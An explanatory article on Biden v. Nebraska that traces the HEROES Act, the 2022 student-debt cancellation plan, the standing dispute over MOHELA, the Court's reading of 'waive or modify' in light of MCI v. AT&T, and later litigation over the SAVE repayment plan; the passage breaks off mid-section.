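# Biden v. Nebraska: the HEROES Act, student-debt cancellation and the limits of emergency statutes

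## What is the HEROES Act, and how did it come to be used to cancel student debt?

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the US Supreme Court ended a federal plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The Court held, six to three, that the Secretary of Education lacked the power to carry it out. He had relied on the Higher Education Relief Opportunities for Students Act of 2003 (the HEROES Act), which lets the Secretary "waive or modify" the rules of federal student aid in a war or a national emergency. He cited the COVID-19 pandemic as the emergency.

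The HEROES Act is an emergency statute, a law that gives officials extra powers once somebody has declared or found an emergency. It is also a delegation, because it lets an official decide by order or rule something that Congress would otherwise have to settle by passing a law. Congress tends to write emergency delegations in general terms because it cannot know what the next emergency will be. The justices in *Biden v. Nebraska* were largely arguing about how much power such terms grant. The Court faced the same question in February 2026, when it held that a different emergency statute did not let President Trump impose tariffs. The question would arise again if a president used emergency powers to stop companies from developing the most capable AI models.

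### Federal student loans and the ways out of them

Congress authorised the first federal student loans in 1958, at up to $1,000 per student per year. The present system grew out of Title IV of the Higher Education Act of 1965, which covers federal loans and grants to students. By 2022 some 43 million people owed $1.6 trillion in federal student loans. Most of that debt is in Direct Loans, which the government makes out of its own funds. The rest is in two kinds of loan that are no longer issued: Perkins Loans, which schools made at low interest to students in serious need, and Federal Family Education Loans (FFELs), which private lenders made under a federal guarantee.

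Congress sets the terms of these loans, including the interest rates, fees, repayment plans and what happens on default. It also decided when a loan can be discharged, meaning that the borrower no longer has to repay all or part of it. The Supreme Court counted only a few grounds for discharge: the borrower dies, becomes permanently and totally disabled, or goes bankrupt, or the school closes, falsely certifies the student, or fails to pay the lender loan money it owes. Separately, some public servants, including teachers, nurses, soldiers, police officers, firefighters and librarians, can have a set amount cancelled after enough years in the job. All of these grounds depend on what happened to a particular borrower or school, or on the work a borrower did.

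### From September 11 to a permanent law

Congress first gave the Secretary a similar waiver power in 1991, to help students serving in the Persian Gulf conflict. The first HEROES Act, of 2001, followed the attacks of 11 September. It let the Secretary waive or modify student-aid rules for people who suffered hardship because of those attacks or later terrorist ones, and it was due to expire at the end of September 2003.

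Rather than let it lapse, Congress passed the 2003 Act, which covers any war, other military operation or national emergency. The House passed it 421 to 1, and the one representative who voted no later said he had meant to vote yes. The Senate passed it by unanimous voice vote.

Nobody in that nearly unanimous Congress seems to have been thinking about mass cancellation. The Act's opening findings, reproduced in the U.S. Code, are six sentences, all about national defence and the people who serve in the armed forces. On the House floor, John Boehner said the aim was to let the Secretary "defer these payments" in a national emergency, and other members also talked about deferring or suspending the loans of troops called up for the Middle East. Some of the discussion was broader, with Howard McKeon, for example, wanting the Secretary to be able to act quickly if something came up that nobody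 had considered.

Congress also set the 2003 Act to expire, in September 2005. It then extended the Act for two years and made it permanent in 2007, stating that the Act dealt with the situation of "active duty military personnel and other affected individuals". "Affected individuals" is a defined term that includes civilians.

### What the Secretary may do under the Act

The operative section, titled *Waiver authority for response to military contingencies and national emergencies* in the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary "waive or modify any statutory or regulatory provision" that applies to Title IV student aid. These provisions are rules, and a loan balance is not a rule, so the Secretary can reduce a balance only by finding a rule whose waiver or modification has that effect.

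The Secretary of Education may waive or modify student-aid rules under the HEROES Act "notwithstanding any other provision of law", except a law that Congress enacts with specific reference to the section granting this power. A waiver therefore normally overrides any conflicting rule elsewhere in the student-aid statutes.

The Act is easy to invoke. The Secretary may act as he "deems necessary" in connection with a war, a military operation or a national emergency, and any national emergency declared by the President qualifies. The Act sets no minimum for how serious the emergency must be and no limit on how long after the declaration the Secretary may act, as long as the connection remains.

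The real limits sit in a list of five purposes. A waiver or modification must be such "as may be necessary to ensure" one of them, and the one that mattered in 2022 protects borrowers who are "affected individuals" from ending up, for that reason, "in a worse position financially in relation to that financial assistance". In plain words, the emergency should not leave a borrower worse off as regards the loan. The other four are narrower:

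- less paperwork for affected individuals, so that they avoid accidental breaches and defaults;
- a fairer calculation of their financial need;
- relief from having to return certain overpayments;
- temporary relief for schools and lenders in disaster areas.

The Act covers four kinds of "affected individual": people on active military duty in a war or emergency, members of the National Guard on qualifying duty, people who the Secretary determines "suffered direct economic hardship as a direct result" of the emergency, and people who live or work in a place that any federal, state or local official has declared a disaster area in connection with a national emergency. The last category doesn't require hardship, so it includes a well-paid lawyer in a disaster area who missed no work. The only thing that might keep her from relief is the requirement that the relief be necessary to stop the emergency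 from leaving her worse off on her loans.

The procedure is quick. The Secretary publishes a notice in the Federal Register and need not invite public comment first, as agencies usually must when they make rules. He does not have to proceed case by case. Within 15 months of first using the power, he must report to Congress on its effects. The notice must include "the terms and conditions to be applied in lieu of" the rules he has waived or modified. The government's lawyers later cited "in lieu of" as a sign that the Secretary could write new terms as well as strike out old ones.

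### Small changes, then the payment pause

The Secretary of Education first used the HEROES Act in December 2003. The Court counted two dozen waivers and modifications in that year's notice, while Justice Department lawyers in 2022 counted more than a dozen. The notice excused affected students from repaying certain grant money received in error, and let public servants qualify for loan cancellation even if the emergency had interrupted their service. The Department renewed the package in 2005 and 2007. In 2012 it updated the package and waived the yearly check on whether a borrower still qualified for certain repayment plans. It renewed the package again in 2017.

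The Department of Education's *Federal Student Aid Programs* (2024) reissued most of the old package for another five years, so it shows much of what the package contained. Students who withdraw from college because of the emergency have 45 days, instead of the usual 14, to accept loan money still due. Students who cannot give written authorisation may give it orally. Someone called up during a degree can keep the loan in its "in-school" status, with no payments due, for up to three years.

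The Court described the changes in this record as minor and mostly procedural. The Justice Department's lawyers described the record as "broad-based relief", since many of the waivers applied to every affected individual, whether or not that person needed them. Both descriptions are accurate, because the waivers covered many people but gave each of them fairly little.

COVID-19 changed the scale. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, and a week later Betsy DeVos, then Secretary of Education, suspended repayments and interest on all federally held student loans. This payment pause was supposed to be short. The Department of Education's *Federal Student Aid Programs* (2022), the notice in which the department later set out the cancellation plan, gives most of the dates on which successive officials prolonged it:

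| Decision | Who made it | Pause to last until |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2020 | Secretary DeVos | 27 March 2020, when Congress stepped in |
| 27 March 2020 | Congress, in the CARES Act (the main pandemic relief law) | 30 September 2020 |
| 8 August 2020 | President Trump | 31 December 2020 |
| 4 December 2020 | The department, at Trump's direction | 31 January 2021 |
| 21 January 2021 | The department, at President Biden's direction | 30 September 2021 |
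| 6 August 2021 | President Biden | 31 January 2022 |
| 22 December 2021 | President Biden | 1 May 2022 |
| Later in 2022 | The Secretary | 31 August 2022 |
| 24 August 2022 | The Secretary | 31 December 2022 |

Congress itself ordered the pause for only about six months of that time, and the executive branch relied on the HEROES Act for most of the rest. The legal basis for the first two weeks is somewhat unclear. The Justice Department's lawyers attributed it to the HEROES Act, while a department memorandum of January 2021 treated the interest relief in those weeks as an exercise of the Secretary's ordinary power to settle claims.

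The Trump and Biden administrations both used the Act to pause payments and interest for everyone with a federally held loan, without checking whether the pandemic had hurt them. Every borrower still owed the principal.

### Two answers to one legal question

The department's lawyers first concluded that the Secretary could not go further and cancel principal. Reed Rubinstein, the Department of Education's principal deputy general counsel, set out that conclusion in *Student Loan Principal Balance Cancellation, Compromise, Discharge, and Forgiveness Authority*, which he signed on 12 January 2021, eight days before Trump left office. He addressed it to DeVos, whose resignation had taken effect four days earlier. He wrote that his office had already reached the conclusion in 2020, in consultation with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its authoritative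 legal advice.

Much of the memorandum is about the Secretary's separate authority under the Higher Education Act to "compromise, waive, or release" claims, which does not depend on an emergency. Rubinstein read that as a power to settle individual cases. Congress had written detailed provisions on who could have a loan cancelled and when, and he thought a general clause could not make them all redundant. He added that Congress funds the loans expecting repayment and does not implicitly give an agency the power to make a decision of "massive economic and political magnitude."

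He made three brief points about the HEROES Act. First, the Secretary may only put affected borrowers back where they would have been without the emergency. Second, the list of purposes mentions avoiding "defaults" and cross-refers to rules on the "return" of loan money, so Congress must have assumed that borrowers would still have to repay their loans after the Secretary acted. Third, "modify" means to change in a minor way, as the Supreme Court held in *MCI v. AT&T*, a 1994 telecommunications case.

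In February 2021 President Biden reopened the question by asking both departments for a memorandum on his power to cancel debt broadly. Members of Congress were soon pressing him to publish the result, according to *Over 80 Democrats Push Biden to Release Memo on Student Debt Cancellation*, from NASFAA, which represents college financial aid officers. The answer came in two opinions, both dated 23 August 2022.

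The longer of the two is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Use of the HEROES Act of 2003 to Cancel the Principal Amounts* (2022), which Christopher Schroeder signed as head of that office. It argues that the duty to repay is a "regulatory provision" the Secretary may waive, because one regulation reads, "A borrower is obligated to repay the full amount of a Direct Loan." Waiving a rule means no longer insisting on it, so the Secretary could remove the duty altogether. If he can do that, the argument continues, then "modify" must let him reduce the duty by any lesser amount. Otherwise he could abolish an obligation or make small changes to it but do nothing in between, which Schroeder thought clearly wrong.

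Rubinstein had relied heavily on the detailed discharge provisions. Schroeder replied that, under the "notwithstanding" clause, the emergency power overrides other provisions unless they mention it by name, and none of the discharge rules does. He also doubted that those rules were the more specific ones. A single forgiveness scheme for borrowers on income-based repayment plans had drawn about 2.17 million people within a few years, which could easily be more than a given military operation or emergency would affect. On "defaults", he replied that a purpose of avoiding them does not require the Secretary to keep some debt in place so that a default remains possible. If a military operation left a soldier permanently disabled and unable to work, he argued, cancelling her loan might be what it takes to leave her no worse off.

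The opinion was more guarded than the headlines suggested, concluding only that a class-wide cancellation "could be" permissible. Schroeder read "because of" to require that the pandemic be a but-for cause of the harm, meaning that the borrower would not have suffered it otherwise. Relief could offset only harm related to the student loan, and only enough of it to return the borrower to the position she would have been in without the pandemic. He read other parts of the Act more broadly. He took "necessary" to mean something like appropriate, and thought the word "deems" gave the Secretary wide discretion. Schroeder also reasoned that because the Act does not require the Secretary to go case by case, Congress must have accepted that some relief would go to people who did not need it.

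Lisa Brown, the Education Department's general counsel, reached the same conclusion in a shorter memorandum, which the Federal Register (2022) published a week later. She argued that the 1994 case was different because the telecommunications law set no clear limit on the power to modify, whereas the HEROES Act limits that power to a list of purposes. She advised that evidence of the pandemic's financial harm should inform both the amount of relief and who received it. She also recommended rescinding the January 2021 memorandum, partly because her predecessors had issued it without the 30-day comment period that the department's rules then required.

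Both arguments had weaknesses. Rubinstein's treatment of the HEROES Act didn't address the word "waive" or the "notwithstanding" clause, the strongest language in the statute for a broad reading. Schroeder's reading had little historical support. No Secretary had used the Act to cancel loan balances before, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates Student Loan Cancellation Policy Under the HEROES Act* (2023) notes, and the floor debate was about deferral. The nearest example he could find was a December 2020 change that applied a more generous standard to some borrowers' claims that they had a defence against repayment, typically because of their school's misconduct. That change would probably reduce principal for some borrowers, but the cancellation plan would reduce it for nearly everyone.

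### The cancellation plan

The Secretary, by then Miguel Cardona, announced the plan on 24 August 2022, the day after the two opinions, and the official notice followed on 12 October. Between those dates, President Biden told an interviewer that "the pandemic is over", but the declared emergency, on which the Act's powers depend, was still in force.

Borrowers qualified if their adjusted gross income (the income figure on a US tax return) was below $125,000 in either 2020 or 2021, or below $250,000 for couples filing jointly and heads of household. The department would discharge up to $10,000 of their debt, or up to $20,000 if they had ever received a Pell Grant, a federal award for students with financial need that ordinarily does not have to be repaid. The plan covered Direct Loans, Perkins Loans that the department held, and FFELs that the department held or that a guaranty agency was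 collecting, if the lender had paid out the money by 30 June 2022.

The notice follows the Act's definitions closely. The federal government had declared every state, the District of Columbia and all five permanently populated territories disaster areas because of COVID-19, so everyone with a Title IV loan was an "affected individual". The relief also had to be necessary to keep these people from ending up worse off, which was a harder requirement to meet. The published notice has one sentence stating that the Secretary had determined this, with a footnote to a web page. The department's fuller explanation was that some borrowers would face a higher risk of falling behind when paused payments resumed in January 2023. But the income caps did not test for pandemic harm, so someone whose pay rose in 2020 still qualified if it stayed under the cap.

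The drafters also took a different approach from Schroeder, who had written mainly about waiving or reducing the rules that require repayment. The notice leaves those rules alone and instead "modifies" the provisions that discharge loans for death, disability, bankruptcy and school closure, adding that the department will discharge the new amounts "notwithstanding any other statutory or regulatory provision". In the next sentence, the drafters call the same measure a "waiver". Modifying the discharge provisions made the plan easier to attack, because opponents could compare the old list of grounds for discharge with the new one.

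The department estimated that about 43 million borrowers qualified. The Court gives the same figure for everyone with a federal student loan, so one of the two must be loosely rounded, but the caps excluded few people. About 20 million borrowers would have owed nothing afterwards. For the other 23 million, the median debt would have fallen from $29,400 to $13,600.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the plan would cancel $430 billion of principal, a little over a quarter of all federal student debt. Its estimate of the cost to the government was lower, at $400 billion, and the department's was $379 billion. A court froze the plan on 21 October 2022, nine days after the notice appeared, and borrowers never received any cancellation.

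## How was the plan stopped, and what became of debt relief afterwards?

Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska and South Carolina brought the lawsuit that froze the cancellation plan. They argued that the Secretary had exceeded his powers under the HEROES Act. Before a court could rule on that claim, at least one state had to show standing, and the case nearly failed on that requirement.

### Why standing was the government's best defence

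The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so nobody can challenge a policy merely because they think it unlawful or unwise. A plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, or be about to suffer one, that can be traced to the defendant's conduct and that a favourable ruling is likely to put right. If several plaintiffs bring the same claim, only one has to pass this test.

The plan was harder to challenge in court than an order closing businesses would be, because giving money away injures few people. Borrowers who received a discharge would be better off, and taxpayers who disliked the cost had only what courts call a "generalized grievance", which is not enough to sue on. The plan also left out FFELs that private lenders still held, so those lenders had no obvious loss. In both cases that reached the Supreme Court, the government argued that the plaintiffs had no standing.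 If that argument had succeeded, the government would not have had to defend its reading of the statute.

### From dismissal to judgment

On 20 October 2022 a federal trial judge in Missouri dismissed the states' suit, holding that none of the six had standing. The states went to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, which the next day barred the department from discharging any debt while it considered their request for an injunction. On 14 November it replaced that temporary order with a nationwide preliminary injunction, which blocked the plan until the appeal was over. The judges thought that Missouri probably had standing, that the states had raised "substantial" questions about the plan's legality, and that it was fairer to leave things as they were in the meantime.

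By then a federal judge in Texas had gone further, vacating the plan (cancelling it outright) on 10 November in a suit brought by two borrowers. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, refused to suspend his ruling while the government appealed, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana notes.

The government now needed two orders lifted, and it asked the Supreme Court to take both cases before the appeals courts had finished with them, saying it wanted to spare millions of borrowers more uncertainty. It filed its request in the Texas case on 2 December 2022, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Department of Education v. Brown*. The Court heard both cases on 28 February 2023 and decided them on 30 June 2023.

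### Missouri and its loan company

Missouri based its claim of injury on lost loan-servicing fees. The Department of Education hires outside organisations to send bills, collect payments and deal with borrowers. One of them is the Missouri Higher Education Loan Authority (MOHELA), a nonprofit corporation that the state created, which earned $88.9 million a year for servicing five million federal accounts. The plan would have cancelled all the debt of roughly half of federal borrowers, and MOHELA would have lost the fee on each account that closed. Missouri estimated the loss at $44 million a year, about half of those fees.

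No justice doubted that MOHELA could have sued over this, and the government conceded the point. But MOHELA had not sued, and the justices split six to three over whether Missouri could sue in its place.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that Missouri could sue over MOHELA's losses because MOHELA was part of the state. Missouri law calls it a "public instrumentality". Two state officials sit on its board, and the governor appoints the other five members and can remove any member for cause. It reports to the state every year, and only the state can abolish it. MOHELA had also spent $230 million on building projects at Missouri's colleges and universities, and almost $300 million on grants and scholarships. The Court concluded that a loss that impaired this work was "necessarily a direct injury to Missouri itself."

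Roberts relied mainly on *Arkansas v. Texas* (1953), in which Arkansas sued Texas for interfering with a contract between the University of Arkansas and a Texas charity. Texas objected that the university was not the state. The Court let the case go ahead because the university was an official arm of Arkansas, so an injury to it under the contract was an injury to the state. Roberts also cited *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had refused to display a political advertisement. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Court held that the First Amendment still bound it because the government had created it and controlled it for public purposes. Roberts concluded from these cases that a state does not lose its right to sue by choosing to act through a corporation.

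Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the states were "classic ideological plaintiffs" who objected to the plan as policy. She pointed out that MOHELA could have sued in its own name but had stayed out of the case. It had played no part in the decision to sue, and Missouri's attorney general had to file public-records requests to get documents about its loan-servicing contract. By law MOHELA's fees are not state revenue, and the state is not liable for MOHELA's debts, so Missouri's treasury would not have lost "one penny". Missouri had never before tried to go to court on MOHELA's behalf, and its supreme court had held in 1979 that a nearly identical corporation, which issues bonds for hospitals and colleges, "is not the state".

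She also thought the precedents were different. Arkansas owned all the property its university used, and the contract was for a medical building on the campus, so the state stood to gain directly from winning. The Court in 1953 had also understood that the university could not sue for itself. In *Lebron*, the Court had repeatedly limited its holding to constitutional rights. A government shouldn't be able to escape the First Amendment by setting up a company, but that doesn't make the government and the company the same party in a lawsuit.

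Roberts answered that the university's governing statute gave it all the powers of a corporation, including the power to sue, so an instrumentality's power to sue could not by itself keep the state out of court. He also pointed out that Kagan had no precedent in which a state was refused standing over harm to one of its instrumentalities. Both points are fair, and they show that earlier cases had not settled the question. But the majority never claimed that any of the $44 million would come out of Missouri's budget. That left the harm to the state's work of helping students, and Kagan replied that a state may not sue the federal government on behalf of its citizens.

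The majority stressed Missouri's control of MOHELA, but if that control was close enough for the two to count as one, it is odd that the state's attorney general needed records requests to see a contract. Kagan ended by quoting Roberts against himself. In his 2007 dissent from a decision that let Massachusetts sue over greenhouse gases, Roberts had complained that loose rules made standing "a lawyer's game".

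### The borrowers who lost

In the Texas case, the justices ruled against the challengers, this time unanimously. The challengers were Myra Brown, who did not qualify for the plan, and Alexander Taylor, who qualified for $10,000 but not $20,000. They argued that the department should have consulted the public before adopting the plan, and did not ask the court to add them to it.

The HEROES Act lets the Secretary skip that step, so they had to argue that the exemption covered only measures the Act authorised, and that the Act did not authorise this one. If the department had consulted them, they might have persuaded it to drop the plan and cancel debt under the ordinary Higher Education Act, on terms more generous to them. The trial judge rejected their procedural argument but vacated the plan anyway, because he thought the Secretary had no power to adopt it.

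In *Department of Education v. Brown* (2023), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the Supreme Court that the borrowers' injury, the lack of relief under the Higher Education Act, could not be traced to the HEROES Act plan. The department had the same power to grant that relief whether or not the plan was lawful, and it was guesswork to suppose that adopting the plan had caused the department not to use it. Courts give some leeway to people who have lost a chance to be heard, since nobody can know what a hearing would have changed, but Alito held that this leeway does not extend to guessing how a decision under one statute might affect a decision under another. The Court threw out the Texas ruling, and with it the order vacating the plan.

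So the challenge depended on Missouri. If two justices in the majority had agreed with Kagan about MOHELA, the plan would have survived both cases unless another of the states' theories of injury had succeeded. The majority did not examine those other theories, which Kagan thought even weaker.

### What a court could do today

The Eighth Circuit would now find it harder to issue the same kind of order. On 27 June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about President Trump's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal courts probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. The majority reasoned that a 1789 law gave the courts only the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity granted at the time, which did not include universal injunctions. A judge may still give the people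 who sued complete relief, even if others also benefit.

The new rule might have made a large difference to the cancellation plan. An injunction limited to the accounts MOHELA serviced would have protected its fees, and the department could have discharged most other borrowers' debts during the appeal. By June 2023, those debts would have been hard to reinstate. Missouri would have argued that such a narrow order could not work, and the Eighth Circuit considered narrowing impractical in 2022, partly because MOHELA had customers nationwide.

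The *CASA* majority expressly left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts vacate a rule for everyone. The Act tells courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that breaks the law, and many judges read this as giving them that power, which the Texas judge used against the plan. An injunction orders officials not to enforce a rule, whereas vacatur removes the rule itself. The Act covers agencies but not the President personally, so it is harder to use against a president's own order. Class actions, in which a few people sue for a whole group, also remain possible.

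Courts have continued to vacate rules. In the summer of 2026, judges in Massachusetts and Washington struck down a department rule that narrowed who could receive public service loan forgiveness, according to Law360's *Trump Public Loan Forgiveness Rule Is Unlawful, Judges Find*. The government maintains that the Administrative Procedure Act does not give courts this power, though it asked for vacatur itself to end the SAVE plan.

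### Relief without an emergency

Hours after the June 2023 ruling, the Biden administration said it would try again under the Higher Education Act, using a separate power to settle claims, a power interpreted narrowly in the January 2021 memorandum. This required steps that the HEROES Act had let the department skip. The Congressional Research Service described a public hearing on 18 July, then a committee of negotiators from the affected groups, then a draft rule. The department published its draft in April 2024. A federal court in Missouri blocked it that October, before it was final, and the department withdrew it in December, a month before Biden left office.

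The Saving on a Valuable Education (SAVE) repayment plan got further. The department had proposed it in January 2023, while the cancellation case was pending, and issued the final rule on 10 July, ten days after losing. Borrowers paid 10 per cent of their income above 225 per cent of the poverty line, and the rate on undergraduate loans was to fall to 5 per cent in July 2024 (Yoder 2026, *The rug's pulled out*). Many people on low incomes owed nothing each month. Any balance left after a set period was forgiven, in some cases after only ten years. The department relied on its standing power to offer repayment plans tied to income, so SAVE did not depend on the pandemic or any other emergency.

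Missouri and several other states sued on 9 April 2024, arguing among other things that the power to set repayments according to income did not include the power to forgive the remaining balance. The Congressional Research Service had predicted that states would reuse the MOHELA theory against other loan policies, and Missouri did so in this case. The order that eventually dismissed the suit, *Missouri v. Trump* in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, describes what followed. In June 2024 the court stopped further forgiveness under SAVE after finding that the states would probably win. The department responded with a hybrid rule that revived forgiveness on the older, slower timetable. The Eighth Circuit told the district court to block both that rule and all of SAVE, and the district court did so in April 2025. Borrowers had meanwhile been placed in forbearance, a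 suspension of payments.

The Trump administration did not defend SAVE. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025, phases the plan out by 1 July 2028. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Education and Missouri agreed to end it sooner. The department said it had agreed to enrol nobody new, refuse pending applications and move everyone in SAVE to another plan.

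The two sides then jointly asked the court to vacate the rule, even though the government said in the same filing that courts cannot vacate rules. Judge John Ross refused on 27 February 2026 and dismissed the case, writing that both sides wanted the same thing and so there was no dispute left for a federal court to decide. The Eighth Circuit reversed him on 9 March and ordered judgment on the settlement, as Orrick's *Eighth Circuit reversal clears path for Biden-Era student loan rule's vacatur* (2026) reports. The rule was vacated a day later. The courts had found only that SAVE was probably unlawful, and the final judgment rested on the parties' agreement.

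### The position in late 2026

Four borrowers sued in Washington on the day of the Eighth Circuit's ruling, saying that the department was unlawfully withholding SAVE's benefits. After the rule fell, they argued that the department should at least let people enrol in REPAYE, the plan SAVE had replaced, because nobody had formally repealed it. In November a judge refused to halt transfers out of SAVE while the case continues. Henderson (2026), in *Judge Lets Education Dept Move SAVE Plan Borrowers to New Plans*, reports that standing was part of the reason. Some borrowers feared owing tax on forgiveness that would have been tax-free if it had come sooner, but the tax authority, not the department, decides what is taxable. On the other claims, the judge found that a court could repair any harm later. The borrowers described monthly payment increases of $14 to $196, and the department disputed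 the largest.

About 7.5 million people were in SAVE when the department announced the transfers. Loan servicers began sending notices on 1 July 2026, giving each borrower 90 days to choose another plan, followed by a final 30. By late October nearly 2 million had chosen one. *Student loan shake-up could impact millions of borrowers* (Blake, 2026) found that up to 5.5 million were still waiting on 10 November, and that some had reportedly passed both deadlines without the department moving them. The main new option, the Repayment Assistance Plan, generally takes 1 to 10 per cent of income, with a minimum of $10 a month. Total student debt reached $1.66 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to El Cronista's *The student loan reckoning is here*.

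The forgiveness that Congress wrote into law survives, but borrowers are waiting a long time for it. Since 2007, the law has let public servants have their remaining balance cancelled after 120 qualifying payments. In November 2026 the American Federation of Teachers and nine borrowers sued the department for delaying those decisions and taking back credit already given. Education Week's *Teachers' Union Sues Trump Administration Over Student Loan Forgiveness* (2026) reports that about 88,000 requests to make up missed months were pending at the end of April, including requests from people who had lost credit while the litigation kept them in forbearance. One plaintiff had made 119 of the 120 payments when the department took 14 off her count. The department blamed coding errors under the previous administration.

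## Why did "waive or modify" not cover mass cancellation?

After deciding that Missouri could sue, the Supreme Court held that the HEROES Act lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" existing rules of federal student aid but not rewrite the Higher Education Act "from the ground up". Chief Justice Roberts concluded that cancelling $430 billion of principal amounted to such a rewrite.

Roberts also argued from the size of the plan, using the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before they find a power of vast significance in a statute. He treated this as an additional ground, writing in a footnote that "the statutory text alone precludes the Secretary's program."

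The ruling formally rests on the meaning of a few words. Roberts interpreted "modify", then "waive", then the two verbs together, and finally a clause about public notices. Kagan thought that taking them one at a time was the mistake, because each part of the Act affects what the others mean.

### "Modify" and the telephone companies

Roberts took his definition of "modify" from *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), which Rubinstein had also cited in his January 2021 memorandum. The case arose under the Communications Act of 1934, which required telephone companies to file their prices, called tariffs, with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and to charge only what they had filed. The section that imposed these requirements also let the FCC "modify any requirement" in it. AT&T had a virtual monopoly when Congress passed the law, and Congress meant public price lists to keep the company's charges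 fair.

By 1979 AT&T had real competitors in long-distance calls. Some people argued that filing rates now burdened new companies and made it easier to fix prices, and between 1982 and 1984 the FCC excused nearly every long-distance company except AT&T from doing so. In 1985 it forbade them to file. MCI, an AT&T rival, challenged the ban and won in the federal appeals court in Washington. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge there, wrote that "modify" suggested "circumscribed alterations", not the abandonment of a requirement.

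MCI continued to leave some of its prices unfiled under the FCC's earlier policy, which had made filing optional. In August 1989 AT&T complained that this was illegal too. The FCC took almost two and a half years to dismiss the complaint and refused to decide whether the policy was lawful, which the appeals court called "a sort of administrative law shell game". Less than two weeks after the court ruled, the FCC announced that its power to modify requirements allowed it to make filing optional. The appeals court disagreed again, and MCI and the government went to the Supreme Court.

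The FCC and MCI lost by five votes to three. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion is mostly about the word "modify". They had relied on *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*, one of whose definitions was "to make a basic or important change in". Courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the FCC needed only to show that the word was ambiguous. Scalia replied that virtually every other dictionary, including those in use in 1934, defined it as making a moderate or minor change. He reasoned that if "modify" could mean both a small change and a fundamental one, it would simply mean "change". He added that one might write that the French Revolution "modified" the status of the French nobility, but only as understatement or sarcasm.

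Scalia found support in the rest of the section, where Congress had made only one exception to the FCC's power to modify. The agency could not require companies to give more than 120 days' notice of a price change. He thought it inconceivable that Congress would guard against a slightly longer notice period yet let the FCC abolish the filing requirement for every long-distance company but one.

Scalia also considered how much the filing rule mattered, contrasting the insignificant loss of a toenail with the tragic loss of an arm. Filing was central to the law, because customers could hardly challenge unfair prices that carriers had not published. The FCC pointed out that over half of long-distance customers still bought from AT&T, whose prices were on file. Scalia answered that dropping the requirement for the other 40 per cent was "much too extensive" to be a modification. As a separate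 ground, he wrote that the law allowed general orders of this kind only in "special circumstances or conditions", and a condition that so many customers shared was hardly special.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, with Justices Harry Blackmun and David Souter. He cited the FCC's evidence that optional filing worked: the number of long-distance carriers had grown from 12 in 1982 to 482 a decade later, as Cetient's *MCI Telecommunications Corp v American Telephone and Telegraph Co* records. Scalia had "considerable sympathy" with the policy argument but thought the FCC should take it to Congress. Ginsburg, by then a justice, joined Scalia's opinion.

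Lower courts followed the definition. When the FCC next tried to let carriers file a range of prices instead of exact ones, a federal appeals court held that the agency's power to modify did not allow that either (ruling on Justia).

### From telephones to student loans

Roberts applied Scalia's definition to the HEROES Act. He also cited *Black's Law Dictionary*, which gives "to make small changes to", and a 2002 copy of *Webster's Third*, the dictionary disputed in 1994. He quoted only the narrower meanings in *Webster's*, such as "alter without transforming". He wrote that earlier Secretaries had used the power to modify in this narrow way when they reduced the number of tax forms borrowers had to file or gave them more time to act.

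The department claimed to be modifying two sections of the Higher Education Act and three related sets of regulations, which allowed discharge only on a few grounds. Its plan would instead discharge debt for anyone below an income cap, which it estimated would cover 98.5 per cent of borrowers. Roberts, borrowing a comparison from Scalia, wrote that the plan had "modified" the provisions only in the sense that the French Revolution "modified" the status of the French nobility. He called the result a "novel and fundamentally different loan forgiveness program".

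Kagan argued that "modify" had to be read with the words around it in the HEROES Act, and did not seriously contest its meaning in isolation. Even Scalia had looked beyond the dictionary to the context, and the context here includes the verb "waive" and the phrase "any statutory or regulatory provision". "Any" has an expansive meaning, she wrote, so the Secretary's power covers the provisions on discharge as well as the others.

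That is correct, but it does not help her much. The 1934 law also had the word "any", and the FCC's lawyer relied on it. In the Supreme Court's transcript of the 1994 argument, the justices ask him whether the FCC could end price filing altogether, and where in the text he finds his distinction between AT&T and everyone else. He replies that on the broadest reading the FCC may modify "any requirement". The word determined which rules the FCC could change, but not how much it could change them. Roberts likewise accepted that the Secretary may alter discharge rules and objected only to how much he altered them.

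The word "waive" gives the government a better answer to *MCI*. The FCC lost because it had removed a requirement when the law let it only modify one, but the HEROES Act gives the Secretary a separate verb for removing requirements. If the 1934 law had read "waive or modify", most of Scalia's dictionary argument would have been irrelevant. The history of the phrase can support either side. Congress first used "waive or modify" in the Gulf War law of 1991, three years before *MCI*, so it cannot have had Scalia's definition in mind then. It repeated the phrase in 2001 and 2003, when drafters could have consulted his definition.

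### What was the Secretary waiving?

Roberts wrote that a Secretary has to waive a particular requirement. "Waive" seems to be the government's best word, because a waiver can remove a requirement entirely, but in the 2022 notice Cardona did not identify any provision he was waiving. In earlier notices, Secretaries had named a rule and announced that affected people need not comply with it. One dropped the rule that students must request a leave of absence in writing, and another suspended the duty of schools and guaranty agencies to pursue defaulted loans while the borrowers were affected.

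According to Roberts, the notice could not have listed the duty to repay among the provisions it waived, because no specific provision of the Higher Education Act creates that duty. Borrowers promise to repay in the promissory notes they sign. Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar, arguing for the government, conceded that "waive" in the HEROES Act could not mean waiving loan balances or the obligation to repay. Roberts contrasted this with a section of the Higher Education Act on overpaid grants, which lets the Secretary "waive the amounts that students are required to return".

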